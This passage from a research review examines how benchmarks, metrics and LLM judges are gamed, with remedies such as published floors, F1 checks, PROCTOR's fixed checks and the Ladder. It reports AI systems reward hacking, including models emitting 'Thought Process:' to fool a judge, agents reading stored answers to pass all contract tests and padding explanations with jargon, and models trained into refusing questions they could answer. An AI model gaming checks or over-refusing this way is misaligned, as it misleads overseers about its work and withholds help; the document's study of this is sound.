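Real agents often fail this way. In one set of 30 runs on a ComtradeBench task, GPT-4o failed 16 times, each time submitting a correctly formatted file with no records and a log recording that it could not fetch the data. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.523 over five runs of the same task without submitting a single correct record. Default credit can therefore distort comparisons between models that nobody has tuned to the benchmark.

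Some tasks in other benchmarks have the same weakness. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A" because the requested information does not exist. Zhu and colleagues found that its LLM judge accepts an empty reply to these questions, and that a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of all WebArena tasks.

KernelBench asks for fast programs to run on graphics processors and tests them on random inputs. One of its tasks is to compute

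mean(softmax(x)).

Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A program that ignores its input values and returns 1/n is therefore always correct. Another task is relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a program that returns only zeros passes. KernelBench also measures speed, and these programs are very fast because they skip the calculation.

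### A forerunner from chemistry

Chemists met a similar problem in 2019 with programs that propose new molecules for drug research. A common benchmark, *GuacaMol* (2018), measures how well such a program learns from a collection of known molecules. *De Novo Molecular Generation via Connection-aware Motif Mining* (2023) describes its five measures:

- validity, the share of outputs that are chemically possible;
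- uniqueness, the share that are not repeats;
- novelty, the share that are not in the training collection;
- KL divergence, which compares the distributions of chemical properties;
- Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which compares features from a neural network trained on molecules, much as FID does for images.

Copying molecules from the training set does well on most of these checks but fails on novelty. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) scored copied molecules alongside its own generators, and the copies got 1.000 for both validity and uniqueness but 0.000 for novelty.

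In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) got around the novelty measure with AddCarbon, a program that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. The result is usually absent from the training collection, so it counts as new. Most drug-like molecules have dozens of atoms, so one more barely changes the properties that the other measures compare. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that AddCarbon achieved near-perfect scores. But a chemist who already has the collection learns almost nothing from AddCarbon's suggestions.

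AddCarbon does slightly more than a do-nothing agent and was designed with the measures in mind, but it didn't need access to the scoring program or a search for a weakness in ChemNet. The five measures reward molecules that are new and resemble known ones, and a trivial change to a known molecule is enough to meet both conditions.

### Requiring evidence, checking validity and publishing the floor

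One remedy is to design every task so that an agent that does nothing fails it. A benchmark could require the agent to record each refusal and its reason in the database. It could also pair each non-refundable ticket with a refundable one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that an agent that always refuses, always agrees or does nothing would fail every pair. Deleting the τ-bench tasks that require no database change would be a worse fix, because it would raise the score of an agent that grants every request.

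Under Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers, correct answers should be too complex to reach by guessing or by a trivial change. They applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability that some of them had helped to build. One of the benchmark's checks gave credit for a certain attack if the command SLEEP, which makes a database pause, appeared anywhere in the database's log, so an agent could pass without the command running. This flaw had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points, and the team corrected it.

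τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks but keeps the old rule. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that it still compares the final database and the required communications with the correct ones. An empty run will therefore still pass any task that requires neither.

Where agents submit files, the benchmark can check validity first and give zero to anything that fails. Shao and colleagues recommend this for WildClawBench, where it removes the empty summary's entire score. It would not stop the invented records in ComtradeBench, because they are in the right format. For those, Zhang and colleagues compared the submitted records with the true ones using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra records. Empty and invented files now score 0. Before the change, when a fixed program also did most of the task for the models, Claude and Kimi tied at 97.5 out of 100, and a simple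 script with no language model scored 96.8. With both the scoring and the fixed program's role corrected, eight models ranged from 0.000 to 0.974. However, the released benchmark still uses the old scoring program by default, so it gives credit for empty files unless the user changes the settings.

The easiest fix is to run a trivial system and publish its score, known as the floor, next to the others. Few benchmarks do this. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, reported a result for a trivial system, in this case a search engine. *GuacaMol* had published two such baselines in 2018, one of which picks known molecules at random. These set the floor too low, since AddCarbon is only slightly less trivial and scores much higher. Some later papers include AddCarbon in their comparisons, such as *Sc2Mol*, which describes a molecule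 generator from 2022.

A published floor also allows a rough correction:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

If scores are rescaled so that a floor of 38% counts as zero, a score of 60% becomes 35%, and the GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes −5%, which is worse than an agent that does nothing. The rescaling assumes that an agent passes every task an empty run would pass, but an agent that issues improper refunds fails some of them. Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't would be more informative.

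Some checks already give trivial systems low scores. Zhang and colleagues tested the part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that compares an agent's software commands with a specification. They submitted five prepared answers to each of 400 tasks. The check passed all the correct commands and rejected all the others, including those with empty arguments.

Stricter checks can also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. Sometimes the agent had completed the task in a way the check did not accept, and sometimes the task was impossible. WebArena, which accepts empty replies to some questions, had wrongly failed 5 of the 23 runs reviewed, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. WorkArena,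 which checks specific fields in business records, had no confirmed errors in 24 runs, but a benchmark with a true error rate of 10% would still have none in 24 runs about 8% of the time.

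## Training language models against an LLM judge

A developer can also train a language model using an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward, so the model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. This is useful when no program can check the answers, and it can bring real improvement, but it can also fail completely. In one training run, a model learned to answer almost every question with only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of its replies correct. Other flaws in a judge are harder to notice because the trained model still gives sensible answers to most questions.

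### The training loop

A typical program repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. An optimiser changes the model's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

One common method, GRPO, decides how strongly to reinforce each answer by calculating

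(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the judge accepts two of eight answers, and an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for the accepted answers and −0.58 for the others. If one accepted answer is correct and the other is an empty phrase, both get 1.73. The phrase then becomes more common in later rounds, where it is rewarded again.

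Training can find blind spots in the judge that nobody has looked for, because random variation in the model's own outputs supplies the candidates. BITE, the program that learned which edits a judge rewards, could choose only from eight edits its designers had listed. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluator may give a valid proof and a convincing fabrication the same score, in which case training favours whichever is easier to produce.

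The search is limited to outputs the model produces, because training can't reward any others. The model would almost never write the null model's elaborate string by chance, but it may well write "Solution" at the start of an answer and stop there.

### When true quality turns down

In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI measured how far a model can optimise against an imperfect scorer before its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford human ratings at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called its score the gold score. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used the results to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against one of the smaller models, whose score they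 called the proxy score. (Leo Gao, who led this work, is not the Gao who led the AdvFD study.)

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the original model. The constants α and β must be fitted for each reward model and method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how fast errors reduce it. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's. The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's answers. For best-of-n selection, the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

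In a made-up example of selection with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is α²/(4β) = 1.

| Candidates n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Beyond 147 candidates, the selected answers get worse on average while their proxy score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, which gives a KL divergence of about 20 and a gain of about 0.9. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than selection to reach its peak, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

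The researchers chose the selection formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A common safeguard, the KL penalty, subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

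Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall. As the arithmetic of selection showed, they make the real gain smaller than the apparent one but never reverse it. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 candidates and a description of a tornado highest among 100. The switch to the tornado answer raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34.

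With 30,000 candidates, the winner was a sentence about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The smaller models learned from its labels and may share some of its errors, so people might have seen quality fall earlier than these curves show.

### What later work added

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers is not the only cause.

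Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they proved that

gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence the developer allows, M the number of comparisons in the training data and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, the limit grows with d = √K, in line with the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support a further gain.

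Best-of-n selection has a divergence of about ln n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons can support roughly ten times as many candidates. But if p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit by only 21%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The gold scores again came from a model, this one with 70 billion parameters.

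### Judges that accept empty openers

A model can learn to fool a judge even when the judge only has to compare an answer with a known solution, which looks easier than scoring quality. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the run in which the small model Qwen2.5-7B, training on 30,000 questions, learned to write "Thought Process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the model's reply, and had to output YES or NO.

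During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and most of the others with phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge's approval rate was about 90%, which would have looked like success to anyone who did not read the replies.

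To find out how common the fault was, the researchers tested many judges with ten empty replies on five sets of questions. The replies included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them. The last column shows how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

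| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

In training, a judge's worst case matters more than its average, because the model can learn to give whichever reply scores highest. Qwen2.5-72B agreed well with people on ordinary answers, but that agreement did not reveal how badly it could fail as a judge.

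The researchers suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the reply. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see those questions to tell whether two answers are equivalent. Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed results, lowering the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raising it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

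Retraining the judge worked much better. The team started with 160,000 graded answers from earlier work and added 20,000 answers by GPT-4o-mini, each cut down to its first sentence and labelled as incorrect. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on this mixture produced Master-RM-7B, which rejects almost all the empty replies even though none of the ten was in its training data. Most of the improvement probably came from the 160,000 ordinary examples, because Multi-sub RM, which another team had trained on those alone, already accepted only 1.1% of the empty replies. The added examples helped most in the cases where Multi-sub RM did worst.

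The paper does not report a new training run with the repaired judge. Such a run would be the real test of the repair, because training would again search for any reply the judge wrongly accepts, including kinds the researchers did not try.

### Which flaws spread to new questions

A wrong verdict does the most harm if the trained model generalises from it. Yue and Vance tested this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026) with 814 training runs. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five open judges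 about the same size as the trained models, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and artificial graders with hand-placed errors.

A judge's errors about individual answers hardly carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of its model's wrong answers to training questions, but 35% to 36% of those to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised wrong answers that the grader accepted.

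A judge's flaw that depends on the form of an answer can affect any question. When a grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, models also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs, and about two thirds of the effect carried over. In one run without a KL penalty, a model gave the same invented sentence as its answer to 590 of 718 new questions because its judge accepted it, so training had produced something close to a null model without anyone designing one. A learned form can also improve answers. With OLMo-2 as the judge, Llama began to answer one set of questions in full sentences and correctly answered a third of those it used to get wrong.

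The most damaging errors affected whole kinds of question. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. The threshold for Llama was 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it rated that answer 96% likely to be correct.

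Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about capitals of former states, but the strict judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of questions about 187 other former-state capitals, which it had known before training and which had not appeared in the training questions. It refused only 1% of questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former-state questions it had refused, so it still knew most of the answers.

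To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. With a more lenient grader, changing the twelve verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

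The strict judges caused 25.5 refusals of known answers per 100 new questions, about as many as the 26.6 caused by graders that rejected right answers at random. The strict judges differed only in concentrating the refusals on certain kinds of question, so a developer who monitored only accuracy and the number of refusals would have missed the effect.

### A jury with shared doubts

A model trained against several judges can still learn to refuse questions it could answer. Yue and Vance built a jury of five judges that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single member, but when set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected eleven of Qwen's twelve correct answers about former states and ten of Llama's. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95%.

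As with ensembles of translation scorers, combining judges helps little when they make the same errors. In a comparison of four judges from different developers, 76% to 88% of the right answers that each judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three.

The grader's strictness was part of the problem. About 83% of Llama's answers to these training questions were right, so a grader that accepts only 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). A looser jury that accepted as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges would have rejected two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, compared with four to eight for the single judges. Yue and Vance did not train with this jury. It might do less damage, but under the strict grader, four rejections were enough to make Llama give up most of the category.

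### Agents that rewrite their own prompts

An agent can exploit its judge even when its parameters don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt, and an automatic score determines which version is kept.

In one prototype, an optimiser revised a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The scoring program then could not read the judge's output and recorded every rating as 3 without reporting an error. Because 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the judge's many 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the new prompt.

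Another optimiser filled every explanation with technical terms that made the judge more likely to pass it. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Agents with access to files also found stored answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test, compared with 68.1% without access. The perfect score revealed the cheating, because one case was faulty and could not be passed honestly.

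Wahi's system, PROCTOR, still has a language model review every new prompt, but fixed checks can overrule its approval:

- A program rejects prompts with too many edits, instructions to read files or run commands, or a changed output format.
- The agents run without access to stored results.
- Some test cases stay hidden from the optimiser.
- The tests include a deliberately impossible case, so a perfect score signals cheating.
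- If the pass rate falls after a change, the system restores the previous prompt.

In about 50 rounds, the checks produced 13 rejections or reversals. Six of them undid changes that the reviewer had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, so the review alone was not enough. But fixed checks catch only what somebody has specified. Filling explanations with terms that the judge scores highly could get past most of them, since it breaks no formatting rule and would raise the judge's score on hidden cases too.

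PROCTOR's best result came from a set of 100 contract cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two more passes. The result makes it less likely that the optimiser had memorised particular cases, but because an LLM judge scored both groups, it does not establish that a lawyer would prefer the new contracts.

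### How much real gain remains

Yue and Vance could measure the real gain from training because their questions had checkable answers. They recalculated the reward using the correct verdicts and put it on a scale from 0 to 100. The table averages their results over the two models and three question sets. The last column gives the share of known former-state capitals that each model refused to name after training on PopQA, one of the three sets.

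| Grader used in training | True reward | Capitals refused, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained models) | 66.7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.9 | 0% / 0% |
| Answer key | 70.1 | 0% / 2% |
| The model's own majority vote | 69.9 | 9% / 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% | 68.3 | 15% / 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 66.7 | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% | 66.0 | 82% / 98% |

Training against the strong judge worked at least as well as training against the answer key, even though the judge saw no reference answers. Its lead came from one question set, NQ-open, where the answer key compared short strings and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. The averages on the other two sets were almost identical. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as right, which may have favoured it, although human annotators agreed with 93% of the decisions they checked and could settle.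 The averages exclude runs in which a model ended up answering "I don't know" to nearly every question. This happened in four of Qwen's six runs with the answer key on NQ-open.

The gain came mostly from the models learning when to abstain. Little of it came from the graders' knowledge, which corrected only about one answer per hundred new questions. Without training, the models could have chosen when to abstain about as well by sampling 32 answers and abstaining when these disagreed, though this takes much more computation per question. The "majority vote" in the table uses agreement between samples as a training reward. It accepts an answer only if at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agree on it, and it almost matched the answer key without a judge or labels. Yue and Vance note that choosing the cut-off still takes a small labelled sample, since 20 was too low for Qwen on one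 question set.

For this task, a much stronger judge worked well as a source of reward, but a judge of the model's own size did not. The results may not hold for essays or advice, where developers have no answer key and rely on judges most. Translation offers some evidence on longer text. Shy-hunyuan-MT trained partly on a language model's grades and still did well with human evaluators, but nobody has compared it with a version trained without those grades.

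## How to tell a real gain from a gamed score

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that researchers first validated most metrics for generated text by checking their correlation with human ratings on one task, and that later studies often found no correlation or an inconsistent one. Even a strong correlation measured on untuned systems is poor evidence about a system tuned to the metric. A developer who sees a score rise therefore needs other tests, which take anywhere from a few minutes of computing to hundreds of human judgements.

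### What one tuned system does to a correlation

Here are made-up scores for five systems.

| System | Metric score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 |
| B | 74 | 68 |
| C | 78 | 66 |
| D | 82 | 76 |
| E, tuned to the metric | 90 | 62 |

If m is the metric score, h the human rating, and m̄ and h̄ their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²).

The correlation for A to D is 92/√(80 × 131) = 0.90. With E included, it falls to 30.4/√(236.8 × 155.2) = 0.16. A developer who validated the metric on A to D would report 0.90 and then rank E first, although people rate it second to last.

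Adding a few tuned systems to the validation set is not enough if the other systems differ widely in quality, because those differences can keep the correlation high. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that the correlation of ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, falls to nearly zero among systems with close scores. An outlier can also raise or lower the correlation. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), most metrics correlated better with human judgments when the set included the uncorrected input sentences, and worse when it included GPT-3.5's corrections. The relevant correlation is therefore the one among systems similar to those the developer wants to compare.

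### Trivial baselines

The easiest test is to score a system that does no useful work, which takes one run and no human ratings. Its score shows how much credit the metric gives for nothing. On τ-bench's airline tasks, such a system scores 38%.

Scoring a trivial system misses any blind spot that the system doesn't trigger. On AlpacaEval, an ordinary constant answer would have scored close to zero, even though the null model's string came first. A developer can extend the test by making worthless edits to real outputs, such as raising a video's contrast or repeating a list, and checking whether the score rises. This finds only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test for.

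### A second metric built on different data

A second metric can reveal gains that come from errors only the first metric makes, but not gains from errors both make. This is why switching from COMET to another neural translation scorer did not help Pombal and colleagues. Averaging many metrics helps only while systems aren't trained on them, and developers have already begun to optimise FDr6, one such average.

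Correlations between metrics can help in choosing one to check a gain. For Czech-to-German paragraphs at WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the two LLM judges and 0.71 between CometKiwi and XCOMET, but only 0.40 and 0.44 between XCOMET and the judges. So for a system tuned to XCOMET, an LLM judge is probably a better check than CometKiwi.

These figures need careful interpretation, because two good metrics should correlate simply by measuring the same quality. If quality and each metric's error have equal variances, and the errors have correlation r, the scores have correlation (1 + r)/2, so two metrics with independent errors would still correlate at 0.5. Human ratings are needed to tell whether the metrics agree because they are both accurate or because they make the same errors.

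### Why evaluators share errors

Two studies in 2023 tested whether using several reward models could prevent the failures that occur when a system optimises against only one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

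A made-up example shows the difference. The penalty here is half the variance of the five scores.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bad, fools one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad, fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

The two cautious rules reject the answer that fools one model, but no rule rejects the answer that fools all five.

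With the cautious rules, Coste and colleagues saw no decline in true quality when selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers, even after deliberately mislabelling 25% of the training comparisons. Reinforcement learning also needed a KL penalty, but only a twentieth as large as with a single reward model. However, they measured "true quality" by the score of a larger model that had also labelled the training data, as in OpenAI's 2022 study.

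Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning seeds per run. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. In one summarisation test, best-of-n selection beat the original model's output 90.0% of the time with an ensemble from different pretraining runs, 87.3% with an ensemble from a single pretraining run, and 85.3% with an average single reward model.

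But all the reward models in an ensemble shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of chatbot answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the outputs so far from the reward models' data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. An evaluator trained on the same preference data overstated the gains, while evaluation with a language model not trained on that data revealed more reward hacking.

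*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the trained system approaches the one that scores highest on the members' average reward, which still includes any bias they share.

Newer judges from different companies also make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average error correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

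k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some pairs were ambiguous, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges provided only 2.67 independent votes.

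Kohli's judges assessed ordinary text that nobody had optimised to fool them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested whether hacks learned against one judge also fool another. Hacks learned against two of its judges partly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, a judge from another model family, but hacks learned against a third hardly fooled it. Changing the judge can therefore expose a hack, but a score that stays high under a new judge may still be inflated.

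### Features that rose with the score

A developer can also count simple features of the outputs, such as lists and words, before and after a change. These counts would have exposed the increases that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles missed. Decreases can be just as informative. When the same researchers trained summarisers for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

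Zhou and colleagues provide a useful checklist of 12 biases in LLM judges. Besides length, formatting and citations, it includes an assertive tone, agreement with the user, precise-looking details, claims of majority support and the order of the answers. To separate bias from ordinary mistakes, they add one such feature to the worse of two answers and count only the pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change.

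Suppose a chatbot's new version wins 58% of comparisons with the old one, but only 51% when the two answers are similar in length. Most of the gain is then associated with length, though the extra length isn't necessarily padding. This kind of comparison only covers features that someone has measured, so it is mainly useful for deciding what human raters should examine.

For agents, evaluators can also check saved records of the runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues examined 84 recorded passes on a benchmark of professional tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). They reran the grader, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's claims with the outcome and repeated the task five times. Only 19 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. The other 65 were not all gamed, because a pass also failed if the grader could not run offline or if the agent's results varied between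 attempts. Tracing can also mistake an invented number for a calculated one if the agent prints it with a program.

### A fresh private test set

Testing a system on new questions that its developer has never seen reveals memorised answers and tuning to particular test items. These questions take more work because somebody has to write them, check them and keep them secret. Public answers can make a test nearly worthless. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known solution was public, and the agent got full marks for reproducing it without any recorded search.

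A private test that uses the same scoring program has the same weaknesses. The null model's developers never used AlpacaEval's prompts, and Yue and Vance found that hacks based on an answer's form carried over to new questions. Feedback can also reveal what the test was supposed to hide. The developers of EdgeBench, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues discuss, reported that agents had reconstructed hidden targets from the feedback.

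### The Ladder

Even with only scores as feedback, a participant who submits often enough can learn about the hidden labels. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A participant submits 500 lists of random guesses, keeps the 250 or so that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer for each label. The kept lists are each right about 50.6% of the time by luck, but their majority vote scores about 58%. On new labels, it would be right only half the time.

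Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that the false gain from this attack grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels. Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, checks whether a new score beats the last displayed score by more than a set margin η. If it does, the mechanism displays the new score rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it displays the old score again. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the display might change as follows.

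| Submission | Actual error rate on the hidden labels | Displayed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.3% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 27% |

The participant cannot tell whether the second submission was slightly better or much worse than the first, so random guesses reveal very little.

The guarantee concerns the best submission so far. With high probability, the displayed score stays close to the error rate that this submission would have on unlimited new data, however the participant uses earlier feedback. The largest gap is at most of the order of

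(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The cube root comes from balancing two errors. With a margin of η, the displayed score can improve only about 1/η times, which limits how much a participant can learn and keeps the overfitting error to about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The margin also adds an error of up to η. A smaller margin reduces the margin error but increases the overfitting error, and the two balance when η is about the cube root of log(kn)/n.

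With 4,000 labels, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises this bound by only about 11%, while √(k/n) grows tenfold. But the bound is loose. At 100 submissions, it is about 15 percentage points times an unspecified constant.

The Ladder did much better than this in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. With 4,000 labels, it showed only a small bias under attack. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo competition on the website Kaggle, and the ranking hardly changed. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest one.

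The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also keeps the score accurate without ensuring that it measures what it is meant to, so a null model that gets undeservedly high scores from the judge on new questions would reach the top with its first submission.

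### How many human comparisons are enough

Asking people to compare outputs is the most direct test, and it can catch faults that nobody thought to measure. Raters should see both systems' outputs for the same input, in random order and without the systems' names.

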